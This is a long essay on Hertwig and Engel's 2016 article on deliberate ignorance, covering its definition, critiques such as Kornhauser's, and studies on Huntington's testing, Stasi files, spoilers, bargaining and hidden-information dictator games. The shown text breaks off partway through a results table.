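# Hertwig and Engel's "Homo Ignorans" and its classification of deliberate ignorance

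## The 2016 article and its definition of deliberate ignorance

Deliberate ignorance is the choice not to know something that one could find out. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, made this choice when he agreed to have his genome sequenced. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero recount in *Cassandra's Regret* (2017) that he stipulated that his result for ApoE, a gene linked to the risk of Alzheimer's disease, be left out of the published sequence and that nobody tell him what it was. The result concerned his own future, and because his genome was being sequenced anyway, he could have learned it with almost no extra effort.

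The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel examine such choices in "Homo Ignorans: Deliberately Choosing Not to Know", a 2016 article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. The article is a conceptual review with no new experiments. Hertwig and Engel collect examples from many fields, sort them by what the ignorant party gains, discuss when choosing ignorance is desirable, and consider how to model the choice.

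Hertwig and Engel were challenging an old assumption that people naturally want to know. Aristotle began his *Metaphysics* with the claim that all men by nature desire to know. In 1983 George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, proposed that the mind survives by taking in information much as the body survives by taking in energy and order. A theorem in decision theory holds that free information never leaves a rational agent worse off in expectation. Hertwig and Engel thought that psychologists had paid rather little attention to ignorance, especially deliberate ignorance. They denied that the wish not to know is an anomaly and argued that it needs its own theories, which must consider the environment as well as the person.

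In *The calculus of ignorance*, a review of Hertwig and Engel's later book on the subject, the psychologist Hills (2022) considers whether choosing not to know is simply the flip side of choosing to know. He decides that it is not, because learning a truth can do more harm than good. Standard theories of how people search for information don't account for such harm. In George Stigler's economic model, a buyer looking for a used car keeps looking until another hour of search costs more than it is likely to save, and what the buyer learns can only help. Watson could have found out easily, but the knowledge itself might have hurt him.

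### What the definition covers

Hertwig and Engel define deliberate ignorance as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information", and they treat "information" and "knowledge" as interchangeable. Most of the later disputes concern particular words in this definition.

"Conscious" means that the person is aware of the question. Someone who has never heard of ApoE is ignorant of her ApoE result, but not deliberately. A conscious decision need not be a reasoned one. In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, a chapter of Hertwig and Engel's *Deliberate Ignorance* (2021), the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser points out that if the definition required reasoning, very few cases would qualify, and those few would probably be rational. The definition would then largely settle by fiat whether ignorance can be rational.

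The phrase "individual or collective" extends the definition to courts, professions and states. American courts typically keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury, so the legal system as a whole chooses not to use information it has.

"Seek or use" covers two different acts. Watson never received his result, whereas a juror told to disregard inadmissible testimony has already heard it and must try to act as if she had not. Disregarding information is much harder than not receiving it. Kornhauser notes that consciously trying to ignore something does not fully remove its effects, and he thinks this is a large part of why medical researchers run double-blind trials instead of telling doctors to forget which patient got the drug.

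Within this wide field, Hertwig and Engel say they care most about cases where the information costs almost nothing extra and could be very useful. These cases are harder to explain than ones where the information is expensive or trivial, which need no new theory.

Hertwig and Engel also exclude ignorance in general, since everyone fails to know almost everything. They exclude ignorance that institutions manufacture in other people, which is studied in a separate field called agnotology. The tobacco industry, for example, worked to keep the public from learning that smoking causes cancer. Suppressed memories are excluded too, because the person has already learned the information and pushed it out of mind. The title uses *ignorans*, the Latin participle for "not knowing", rather than *ignoramus*, which in English means a dunce. Someone who could know something but decides against it isn't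 necessarily a dunce.

Hertwig and Engel sort what remains by function, meaning what a person or group gains by not knowing:

- regulating emotions and avoiding regret
- keeping suspense and surprise
- improving performance
- gaining a strategic advantage, which takes in bargaining and persuasion, disciplining one's later self, eschewing responsibility, and avoiding liability
- staying impartial and fair
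- managing information so as not to overload a limited mind, which they call cognitive sustainability

### Cases at the edge

Kornhauser sorts by concept instead of function, and his distinctions help show which cases the 2016 definition covers. "Ignorance", he observes, can mean that a person lacks knowledge or that she has it and disregards it. In weak disregard she sets the fact aside, so her choice would be the same whatever the fact was. In strong disregard she assumes the opposite of what she knows. For example, a physicist who "ignores" friction in a model of a ball rolling down a slope assumes that there is none. "Deliberate" also has two readings. A person may choose directly not to know something, or she may choose to learn something else and end up ignorant as a result. Kornhauser uses these distinctions to build six candidate definitions, the strictest of which admits only an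 intentional lack of knowledge.

Someone using a rule of thumb called take-the-best to choose between two flats ranks her criteria and compares the flats on the most important one. She takes the flat that does better, and moves to the next criterion only if they tie. If distance from work decides the matter, she ignores the rent, the noise and the state of the plumbing, even if she knows them. This is weak disregard, and the definition covers it because of the words "or use", provided she adopted the rule knowingly. Kornhauser asks whether deliberate ignorance should also include rules that evolved, or that people follow without intending to. Hertwig and Engel's wording excludes these cases because nobody has made a conscious choice, so whether a given rule counts may depend on who is following it.

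Most forgetting falls outside the definition for the same reason. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero exclude it because memory works mostly automatically, even if forgetting is sometimes beneficial. Kornhauser is less sure that forgetting can be clearly separated from deliberate ignorance, since a deliberate decision to remember one thing can be an implicit decision to forget another. Whether that implicit decision counts as "conscious" depends on whether the person had the second thing in mind.

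A sealed criminal record raises a different problem, because one party makes the choice and another is kept ignorant. The legislature decides to seal the record, and the employer does not know what is in it but may very much want to. The employer's ignorance is therefore not deliberate, although the society's is if one accepts that a society can decline to use information in its own archives. Kornhauser finds the same split in the double-blind trial, where the experimenter makes the choice and the doctors, patients and data analysts are kept ignorant.

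A reader may stop after the first paragraph of an article because she has a train to catch, or because she can guess what the rest will reveal about the factory that made her shirt. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases, but only in the second has she chosen not to know. The review article *Partial ignorance* (2025) deals with people in the second situation, who want to act selfishly and keep a good image but cannot escape the inconvenient facts entirely. It proposes that they limit their exposure to those facts, look for information that contradicts them, or interpret them in a self-serving way. Limiting exposure fits the 2016 definition well, but the other strategies fit it badly, because a person looking for contrary evidence is seeking information, and a person who bends an unwelcome fact to suit herself is using it, though dishonestly. If partial ignorance serves the same purpose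 as full ignorance, as the review suggests, then a definition based only on whether people seek or use information will leave out some of the ways they protect themselves from it.

Kornhauser asks whether Liza, a student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science, has chosen to be ignorant of physics. One could say she has if she considered a physics course and turned it down, but the 2016 definition does not cover her if she never thought of physics. A physics course also takes many hours, so her case differs from those that interest Hertwig and Engel most, in which useful information is easy to get. Kornhauser raises a similar difficulty with a map application that Liza intentionally downloads and relies on when she drives, without foreseeing that she will gradually lose her ability to find her own way.

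### Groups, costs and a fuzzy edge

The definition is harder to apply to collective ignorance than to any of these. A choice is conscious if someone has it in mind, and Kornhauser suspects that talk of a group's mind is only a metaphor. He imagines a sales manager who gives fraudulent figures to the chief financial officer. She uses them in a report to the chief executive, who then makes false public statements in good faith. The manager knew about the fraud but did not make the statements. Whether the company knew depends on whose knowledge one imputes to it, and so does any verdict on its responsibility.

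A group may be unable to act on something that every member knows, because no member realises that the others know it too. Deliberate ignorance might then consist in stopping people from learning what their neighbours know. In Kornhauser's reading, some internet censorship works this way, and the regime keeps opponents from uniting by making it hard for them to find out how many they are.

He also objects to the emphasis on low cost, which he thinks fits poorly with an interest in groups. He makes this point in passing, but the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, can illustrate it. A former East German can easily ask to read the file kept on her, but the state that opens the archive must pay for staff and rules of access, and deal with the consequences when people discover which of their friends informed on them. If the definition required low cost, it would exclude collective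 cases like this one. Kornhauser adds that the restriction does little to help anyone who wants to know when ignorance is rational. High cost may be an obvious reason to forgo information, but such cases still fall under that question.

I think part of this objection rests on reading the definition too strictly.

Kornhauser treats low cost and high benefit as part of Hertwig and Engel's definition, but they say only that such cases especially interest them. He also thinks they propose the strictest of his six definitions and occasionally drift towards including disregard, but the words "or use" in their definition include disregard from the start. He is right that their clearest cases are individual ones, and that the collective cases need an account of who knows and who decides.

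Engel and Hertwig later replied that the concept has a firm core and a fuzzy edge. Watson's case is plainly in the core, and Liza's neglect of physics is at the edge or beyond it. This seems a fair answer for a term meant to open up a field, and Kornhauser himself holds that the right definition depends on the questions one wants to ask. But researchers who count how often people choose ignorance will get different totals depending on where they set the boundary.

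### A narrower definition and an older name

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero define deliberate ignorance narrowly, requiring that the person would decline the information even if it were free and that the question matters to her personally. Of the questions that interest her, N<sub>i</sub> is the number whose answers she does not know, and N<sub>di</sub> is the number of those whose answers she does not want to know. Deliberate ignorance exists whenever N<sub>di</sub> is greater than zero. Hertwig and Engel treat cases where the information is cheap and useful as the most interesting ones, whereas Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero come close to requiring both features, with personal interest in place of usefulness.

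This version is much easier to use in a survey, since researchers can simply ask people whether they would want to know. But it excludes people who have information and decline to use it, so it doesn't cover take-the-best. It also covers only individuals and rules out ignorance that arises because another party withholds the facts. That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with some of Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's own examples. They list fairness among the motives for deliberate ignorance and illustrate it with a jury that does not hear about a defendant's record, but the court withholds that record from the jurors. The broader definition fits that example better.

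Hertwig and Engel also decline to use "information avoidance", the older term in health research and economics for behaviour meant to prevent or delay learning available but possibly unwanted information. The term fits Watson, but it fits less well when expectant parents ask the doctor not to reveal the baby's sex, because they may be happy with either answer and only want the surprise. An orchestra that auditions players behind a screen isn't afraid to see them, and "avoidance" does not describe a juror who has already heard testimony and sets it aside. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also remark that medical researchers often link not wanting to know with self-deception, dishonesty and shirking responsibility. A neutral term is more useful for asking when choosing not to know is a good decision.

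### Uptake

The article found readers outside psychology fairly soon. Wagner (2019) recommended it in *21st Century Economics*, a collection of economic ideas worth remembering, and in March 2019 economists, psychologists, legal scholars, anthropologists, historians and computer scientists, among others, met in Frankfurt for several days to discuss the subject. The resulting book, *Deliberate Ignorance*, has more than 40 contributors and begins with a slightly adapted version of the article. In November 2024 Shalvi, Baumert and colleagues (2024), in *Call for Submissions for a topical issue in Current Opinion in Psychology*, invited papers on "willful ignorance", which they define as actively choosing to avoid, disregard or remain uninformed about information. The articles appeared in 2025 and 2026. Definitions still vary. Ben-Gurion University's *Current Opinion in Psychology* page, which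 presents two of the contributions, describes willful ignorance more narrowly, as avoiding information that is free and clearly beneficial. The 2016 article had 129 citations as of 1 February 2024, according to Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024). "Nudging and Boosting", which Hertwig published with a different co-author in the same journal a year later, had 384.

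## Not knowing to manage feelings, suspense, performance and attention

The neuropsychologist Nancy Wexler devoted her career to the genetics of Huntington's disease, an incurable and fatal brain disorder that killed her mother. She and her sister had meant to take a predictive test, but when one became available, both decided against it. *Age Differences in Deliberate Ignorance* (Hertwig, Woike and Schupp, 2021) quotes her explanation that "living with ambiguity is not that bad". Wexler revealed in 2020 that she has the disease, and said she didn't think she could have lived with the knowledge.

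Her choice is an example of emotion regulation, the first function on Hertwig and Engel's list. The test could have brought her great relief or a dreadful certainty. Someone who expects the dread to outweigh the relief can protect her peace of mind by not finding out. Hertwig and colleagues point out that she could hardly take the test and then disregard the result. People also avoid regret by declining information that might show they should have decided differently.

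### Untaken tests and uncollected results

Hertwig and Engel report that only 3% to 25% of people at high risk of Huntington's disease take the test, and that up to 55% of people tested for HIV never collect the result. Some of the people who declined the test or didn't collect their result had reasons other than fear.

Researchers usually calculate the uptake of Huntington's testing by dividing the number of people tested by the estimated number at risk. Creighton and colleagues (2003) found an uptake of roughly 18% in Canada, which leaves about 82% untested. The at-risk group includes people who had never heard of the test or lived far from a clinic, and nobody knows how many of the untested made a conscious choice. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a Canadian figure of only about 10% for adults with a family history who chose not to have an earlier version of the test. The gap probably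 depends on whether researchers count everyone at risk or only people already in touch with a testing programme.

The HIV figure counts people who gave a sample but did not return for the result. The economist Rebecca Thornton studied why people stay away in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (2008). Her team tested villagers in Malawi at home and gave them vouchers of randomly varied value, which they could cash if they collected the result at a nearby centre. Only 34% of those offered nothing came, and even the smallest payment doubled that share. People who strongly dreaded the result would be unlikely to come for so small a sum, so many must have stayed away because of the trip itself or a mild reluctance. About 20% stayed away despite the money, as Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero mention, and that share is a better guide to how many people firmly prefer not to know.

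### Regret theory

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero offer a formal account of such choices. Suppose a woman could find out today when she will die. For each possible answer *j*, knowing has a value v<sub>j</sub>, which is the benefit of knowing (she can plan, for example) less the emotional cost. Ignorance always has the value zero, because the theory measures everything from there. Her anticipated regret is the difference between the value of the option she chooses and the better of the two options, given the same answer:

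AR<sub>j</sub> = v<sub>j</sub> − max(v<sub>j</sub>)

She then chooses the option whose worst possible regret is smaller. In practice, she finds the answer whose value is furthest from zero and wants to know only if that value is positive.

In Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's example, a 20-year-old gives an early, an average and a late death the values −10, 0 and +10. The worst regret is 10 whether she asks or not, so she is indifferent. A 50-year-old, for whom an early death is much closer, might give the values −50, 0 and +20. She could regret knowing by 50 but not knowing by only 20, so she prefers ignorance. They predict more generally that the closer people are to an event, the less they want to know about it, which they call the time-to-event hypothesis.

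This rule does not use probabilities, which suits questions such as whether one's marriage will end in divorce, where few people could state the odds. But it also gives a remote chance of terrible news as much weight as a likely one, which seems wrong for medical tests with known odds. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero suggest extending the theory to such cases.

### What the surveys found

To find out how common these preferences are, they had interviewers visit 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain and ask about ten events. Between 86% and 90% of the Germans did not want to know when or from what cause they or their partner would die, or whether a new marriage would end in divorce. The Spanish figures were similar. Only about 1% in either country wanted to know all the answers. Refusal rates for real medical tests are typically between 10% and 30%, according to the same article. The gap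 isn't surprising, because nobody can look up the date of their death, so respondents gave up nothing by saying they didn't want to know.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero tested the theory that regret drives deliberate ignorance by checking whether people who avoid regret in other choices also choose ignorance more often. Someone who takes €40 for certain instead of an even chance of €100 never learns what the lottery would have paid, and so has nothing to regret. Buying optional insurance also avoids regret. Risk-averse people and insurance buyers did choose ignorance more often, but the differences were small. People who were risk averse about gains chose it 4.0 percentage points more often on average, and people who were risk averse about losses 3.2 points more often. Insurance buyers chose it more often in 33 of 40 comparisons, with average differences of 1.8 to 4.1 points depending on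 the policy.

Age also mattered as they predicted. Of respondents aged 18 to 35, 87.3% did not want to know when their partner would die, compared with 92.3% of those over 50. But one comparison they present as support goes the other way in their table. The hypothesis implies that married people should be more reluctant to know whether their marriage will end in divorce, yet 84.0% of them did not want to know, compared with 87.6% of unmarried people. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other variables. They acknowledge that they never measured how much regret anyone expected to feel, so the evidence for regret is indirect.

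In *Uncertainty about paternity*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2024) used the same surveys to ask men about DNA tests. In both Germany and Spain, only 4% of fathers had tested whether a child was theirs. Of the men without children, 38% in Germany and 33% in Spain said they would order a test if they had a three-year-old, most of them without telling their wives. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero see this difference as more evidence for the time-to-event hypothesis, since fathers are closer to the possible regret than childless men.

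The comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets what fathers had done against what other men imagined doing, and people often fail to do what they say they would. A father who has never ordered a test may also trust his partner. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero reply that the respondents did not think mistaken paternity was rare. On average, Germans estimated that it affected 10% of fathers, and Spaniards 20%. (The authors cite a meta-analysis that puts the actual rate at 2% to 3%.) But a man can believe this of other families without doubting his own, and the authors acknowledge that they did not examine trust between partners. Some of the 96% surely chose not to know, but the survey doesn't measure how many.

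Hertwig and colleagues studied age more closely, with 1,910 German residents aged 21 to 99. They described 13 situations and asked people whether they would want the information in each. About 90% did not want to know the date of their death, while about 21% preferred not to know whether an antique statue they had bought was genuine. The median share choosing ignorance across the situations was 51%. Respondents aged about 50 and over chose ignorance noticeably more often than those in their twenties, and the gap was widest for two questions about genetic disease. Age was the strongest predictor the researchers found, but it explained only about 5% of the differences between people.

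The researchers suggest that older people, with less time ahead of them, care more about feeling well now than about collecting information for later. Age made no difference on a survey question about hiring, where ignorance of an applicant's sex and looks would serve fairness, and this supports an emotional explanation. Still, older people may have less use for a genetic result, and people born in the 1930s may differ from people born in the 1980s for reasons unrelated to ageing. The researchers acknowledge that a single survey can't separate these explanations.

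Their results also cast some doubt on regret theory. Once they took age and personality into account, willingness to take risks no longer predicted deliberate ignorance. They measured this willingness with one question about risk-taking in general, whereas Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had used a lottery, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. But if a dislike of risk and a dislike of knowing had the same source, one would expect some link between them in these data too.

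### The unread Stasi files

All these respondents were answering hypothetical questions or, in the fathers' case, reporting something they had not done. Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, asked people about a real choice, whether to read their Stasi files. The Stasi archive opened at the end of 1991, and by the end of 2020 nearly 2.17 million people had applied to read their files. In a separate survey, only 28% of those who thought they might have a file had asked to see it. Hertwig and Ellerbrock estimate from this that more people have left their files unread than have read them.

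They gave 134 people who had not applied a list of 15 possible reasons and let them choose as many as they liked. The most common, at 78.4%, was that the information no longer mattered to their lives. The next most common were the possibility that colleagues (58.2%) or friends and relatives (54.5%) had been informants, and the fear of losing the ability to trust (44.0%). Of the respondents, 40.3% mentioned the bureaucracy, 38.8% thought they already knew what was in the file, and 29.1% doubted that it was accurate.

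Most of these people said the file was irrelevant, but interviews with 22 others suggest that people who give this answer often have other reasons. Taken literally, the answer would exclude those who gave it from the cases that interest Hertwig and Engel, because information that no longer matters has little value. One man interviewed used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times, but he also said that knowing who had informed on him could haunt him for life and destroy friendships. Another complained about the forms, then almost immediately said that he did not want to be disappointed by reading who had betrayed him. In the survey, only one of the 105 people who called the file irrelevant gave no other reason.

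Emotion regulation explains much of the refusal to read Stasi files, but not all of it. One interviewee, who still felt loyal to East Germany, refused to "beg" a reunified state for a file he regarded as his own. His refusal was a political protest, which is hard to place among the six functions. Others wanted to spare their families a quarrel, or to spare the informant, whom a pastor described as probably a victim of the Stasi as well. They were protecting a relationship as much as their own feelings. Doubts about the files' accuracy are another kind of reason, because they concern the value of the information rather than the benefit of not having it.

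The participants volunteered after hearing about the project, and none of those interviewed reported severe persecution such as imprisonment. People who suffered more may have had stronger reasons to look. The percentages are therefore a better guide to the range of motives than to how common each one is.

### Seeking out bad news

People sometimes avoid painful news and sometimes seek it out. Shani and Zeelenberg (2026), in *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst*, explain both as emotion regulation, in which people weigh the emotional pain of knowing against the discomfort of not knowing. A person may put off learning a truth that is useful but painful, or seek out distressing information that she can't use, because the uncertainty has become harder to bear than the answer.

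This fits the Stasi case well, since some people could live with a suspicion and others could not. It also makes the idea harder to test, because if both reading the file and leaving it shut count as emotion regulation, neither choice can refute the explanation. To predict what someone will do, researchers would need to measure beforehand how much the uncertainty troubles them and how much they fear the answer. Current regret theory includes only part of this, because it sets the value of ignorance at zero and has no separate term for the strain of not knowing.

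### Suspense and surprise

Hertwig and Engel put suspense and surprise in a different class from Wexler's case, although a reader who avoids turning early to the last page of a detective novel is also looking after her feelings. They separate the two because a plot has no instrumental value, so knowing who the murderer is won't help the reader make a better decision about anything. For the same reason, these cases lack the large potential benefit from knowing that makes deliberate ignorance most interesting to them.

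The sex of an unborn child is a harder case, because parents can use the information to prepare. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero found that 40.3% of Germans and 34.7% of Spaniards would not want to know it before the birth. They could compare these answers with the choices of real parents. Researchers at a Boston hospital asked 1,340 women and their partners just before an ultrasound examination, and 42% did not want to know. Most of these gave surprise and suspense as the reason, while the most common reason for wanting to know was planning. Hypothetical and real choices match far better here than they do for illness.

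Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero bring suspense under regret theory by counting the lost surprise as a drawback of knowing. The mathematics works equally well for both classes, but their data suggest that the two differ. People who declined one piece of bad news usually declined the others too, but wanting to be surprised by a football result barely predicted whether someone wanted to know if there is life after death. The average correlation among the five "positive" events was only 0.14. Some of those events fit the label poorly. One question concerned a sapphire bought abroad for €2,000, which the owner could have tested for €50 but could not return. Nearly half the Germans would not have it tested, and presumably many of them wanted to avoid disappointment.

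Studies disagree on whether not knowing the ending makes a story more enjoyable. In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (2011), Leavitt and Christenfeld gave 819 people short stories to read, some with a paragraph beforehand that revealed the ending. On average, readers liked the spoiled versions better. In Johnson and Rosenbaum's *Spoiler Alert* (2015), however, 412 readers rated unspoiled stories as more suspenseful and more enjoyable. Given these mixed results, any harm from spoilers is probably smaller than most people assume, at least for short stories that researchers choose, though a fan who has waited a week to watch a recorded final has more to lose.

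### Performance

The third function of deliberate ignorance in Hertwig and Engel's classification is improving performance. Their main evidence comes from research on feedback. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from earlier experiments, covering more than 23,000 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in over a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback does harm when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. A pianist who hears that she is doing badly may start to think about what kind of pianist she is instead of the next bar.

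This shows that ignorance can help, but not that people choose it for this purpose. In nearly all such experiments, the researchers decided who would get feedback. Because feedback helps more often than it hurts, someone who always refused it would probably do worse overall. To benefit, she would have to know in advance which feedback would distract her, and the meta-analysis is only a partial guide to that.

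*More Effort with Less Pay* (Huck, Szech and Wenner, 2015) comes closer to studying an actual choice. Participants did a tedious task for a randomly assigned piece rate, either high or low, and could choose whether to learn the rate before they started. Some preferred not to know, even though the information was useful for judging what their effort would earn. People who worked without knowing their rate performed better, and the results suggest that this was not simply because the best workers had chosen ignorance. Someone who doesn't know her rate can keep hoping it is high, whereas learning that it is low would give her a reason to slow down. But the extra effort may not be in her interest, because if the rate turns out to be low, she has worked harder for very little money.

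Most new businesses and many other ambitious projects fail, and Hertwig and Engel speculate that people may need to ignore these base rates in order to start at all. In the survey by Hertwig and colleagues, about 36% said they would rather not know their chances of succeeding in a new business. But nobody has shown that such people found more businesses or better ones, and some of them would have been better off not starting one.

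### Limited attention

The argument for cognitive sustainability rests on the fact that people can attend to very little at once. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Even free information takes up attention that could have gone to something else. A person who decides in advance to ignore some of it can attend to what matters more to her.

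Hertwig later developed this idea with others into advice for internet users. In *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020) point out that companies design websites to capture and keep attention because their profits depend on it. They present deliberate ignorance as one of several mental tools people can learn in response. *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* calls this skill critical ignoring, which means choosing what to ignore and where to direct one's limited attention. In the World Economic Forum's *Critical thinking is great, but in a world full of information* (2023), the same researchers add that critical ignoring is more than not paying attention, and that critical thinking alone is not enough when there is so much information to evaluate.

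They recommend three strategies. In self-nudging, a person removes temptations from her surroundings, for instance by deleting an app. In lateral reading, she leaves an unfamiliar website almost at once and checks elsewhere who is behind it before deciding whether to read on. In the third, she does not reward trolls with a reply.

Lateral reading has the most direct evidence. Wineburg and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 American high-school students who had six lessons in the technique with 228 who had their usual classes. The first group improved more at judging whether online sources were credible, but the study did not show that they then ignored more unreliable information in their own time. Lateral reading is an odd kind of ignorance, since it begins with a search for more information.

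The nearest large test of self-nudging is an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users became somewhat happier and less politically polarised than users who stayed on, but knew less about the news. Giving up a whole platform for money is cruder than what advocates of critical ignoring have in mind.

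The loss of news knowledge matters for the most recent version of the argument, *Critical ignoring when information abundance is detrimental to democracy* (2025). Lewandowsky and Hertwig argue there that too much information can harm democracy, partly because it lets falsehoods spread and partly because people cope with it in ways that make it harder to hold politicians to account. They propose new techniques of critical ignoring that should help people cope without adding to the harm, but these are only recommendations so far. A fair test would have to check whether people who use them skip the misleading material and still notice when a politician has done something wrong.

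## Not knowing to gain advantage, avoid blame or stay impartial

The functions that Hertwig and Engel call strategic usually depend on a reaction, whether from an opponent, a judge or the person's own later self. By contrast, Nancy Wexler's decision not to take the Huntington's test would have protected her peace of mind even if nobody else had known about it.

### Bargaining

Suppose two hikers, Ann and Bo, have lost each other on opposite sides of a hill. Each has a radio. Each gains 10 from meeting and loses 6 by crossing the hill. If only one crosses, the one who waits gets 10 and the one who crosses gets 4. If both wait, they get nothing, and if both cross, they miss each other and lose 6 each.

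Rather than argue with Bo, Ann announces over the radio that she will wait at her tent, then switches off her receiver. She can't hear him refuse, so refusing gains him nothing. He gets 4 if he crosses and 0 if he waits, so he crosses.

For this to work, Bo must believe that Ann cannot hear him and that she won't switch the receiver back on when he fails to appear. If he doesn't know that the receiver is off, he may radio back that he is waiting too, and they will both spend the night alone. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that ignorance can help a player if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account.

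Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested Schelling's idea with an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other rejects it. The proposer could offer option A, which gave her €6, or option B, which gave her €4. The responder's payoffs were set at random to either €1 from A and €5 from B, or €5 from A and €1 from B. The responder always knew which payoffs applied.

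When the researchers hid the responder's payoffs from proposers, 15 of 16 responders were willing to accept A even though it left them with €1. When proposers knew the payoffs, only 11 of 16 were. Other proposers could choose whether to look for free, and the responder learned what they had chosen. About 24% of them chose not to look, which helped them less than imposed ignorance had helped the others. Responders accepted the €1 offer from 58% of ignorant proposers (only 7 of 12) and 40% of informed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

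Staying ignorant helped proposers more when responders could not tell whether it was deliberate. In one version, attempts to look failed half the time, so an ignorant proposer might have tried to look. Responders accepted 68% of bad offers from ignorant proposers, who earned significantly more than informed ones. When responders would never find out whether the proposer had looked, only 12% of proposers stayed ignorant, which suggests that many who stayed ignorant in other versions wanted the responder to know it.

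Unlike Ann's advantage, this one comes from how the responder feels about the offer. A responder who accepts the bad offer gains €1 whatever the proposer knew, so he would always accept if he cared only about money. He rejects the offer when he takes it as an insult, and it is harder to feel insulted by someone who didn't know what she was offering.

The person who receives an offer may also prefer not to know how fair it is. *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024), which Engel co-wrote, reports a study in which some responders could choose whether to find out how much money the proposer had started with. For example, they were told that they could have 10 cents and that the proposer had started with either 20 cents or a dollar, and they could click to see which. Of the responders given this choice, 53% did not click. They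 rejected 6% of unfair offers, while those who clicked rejected 39%.

The overall rejection rates suggest that ignorance itself did not calm people down. Responders who had the choice rejected 21% of the time and those whom the researchers informed 19%, a difference that was not significant. Offer and colleagues conclude that people inclined to punish chose to look, while the others did not bother or did not want to. The share who ignored the information also depended heavily on the instructions. In a pilot study, it was 25% with one set and 64% with another.

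### Disciplining one's later self

A person can bargain with herself in much the same way. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model someone whose preferences change over time because she gives extra weight to the present. She can learn for free how much a pleasure will harm her later, but she may choose to stop before she knows.

Suppose a non-smoker expects a cigarette to give her pleasure worth 10 and cause later harm of either 16 or 28, with equal probability. The expected harm is 22. When she plans for next week, she weighs pleasure and harm equally and wants to abstain. But when somebody offers her a cigarette, she counts the harm at only half its value. Half of 22 is 11, which is still more than 10, so she will refuse as long as she stays ignorant of the actual harm.

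Now suppose she looks up the risk. If the harm is 28, she will refuse as before. If it is 16, she will count it as 8 when the cigarette is in front of her, and smoke. From her present point of view, that is a loss of 6. Finding out therefore leaves her 3 worse off on average, so she is better off keeping her exaggerated fear.

The argument depends on what she might learn. If the possible harms were 4 and 40, the average would still be 22, but smoking would be worth it for her if the harm were 4, and she would gain 3 on average by finding out. Ignorance helps her only when the true harm is low enough to tempt her but high enough that she would regret giving in. According to *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, every equilibrium of the model with this kind of ignorance leaves all the person's successive selves better off than full learning would.

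It is less clear that many people do this. In an experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. They seem to have used ignorance as an excuse to indulge, which is the reverse of self-discipline. Some evidence points the other way. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, review experiments in which some participants avoided learning their own payoffs to commit themselves to being generous, but they describe this behaviour as rare and fragile.

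### Eschewing responsibility

Far more research deals with people who avoid learning how their choices affect others. Most of it uses the hidden-information dictator game, which Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). One player, the dictator, chooses between two ways to divide money with a recipient who has no say. In the ordinary version, A gives the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while B gives them $5 each. *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (2022) recounts that only 26% of dictators took the selfish option.

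In the hidden version, the dictator still saw that A gave her $6 and B gave her $5, but the recipient's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, with A giving him $5 and B giving him $1. She could click a button to find out which, but 44% of dictators did not. Among dictators whose payoffs were in fact the same as in the ordinary version, about 63% took the $6.

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people want to seem fair, even to themselves, more than they want to be fair. A dictator who hasn't looked can tell herself that she would have been generous if she had known. Vu and colleagues tested this result in *Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants. When they had the choice, about 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the researchers provided it.

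The 40% is an average of very different results. In 14 of the published studies, Grossman and Hua found rates from 16% to 73%. Some of the variation comes from details that should hardly matter to someone determined to find an excuse. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, changed what happened if dictators did nothing. When they had to click to become informed, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25% did, and when they had to click to remain ignorant, only 3% did.

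*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Vu and colleagues had inferred a selfish motive partly from the fact that people who don't look usually choose the selfish option. But for a dictator who hasn't looked, option A pays her a dollar more, and the recipient gets $3 on average from either option, so she has no reason to choose B even if she cares a great deal about the recipient. Someone who didn't look because she was bored, or because she hates making hard choices, will therefore choose the same option as someone who wanted an excuse.

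To separate these motives, tho Pesch and colleagues had 878 people make decisions in three contexts over about ten days. Each person decided twice in each context, once with all payoffs visible and once with some hidden behind a button.

| Context | Choice | Stayed ignorant | Shift in choices when ignorance was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self–other | Money for oneself or for a charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
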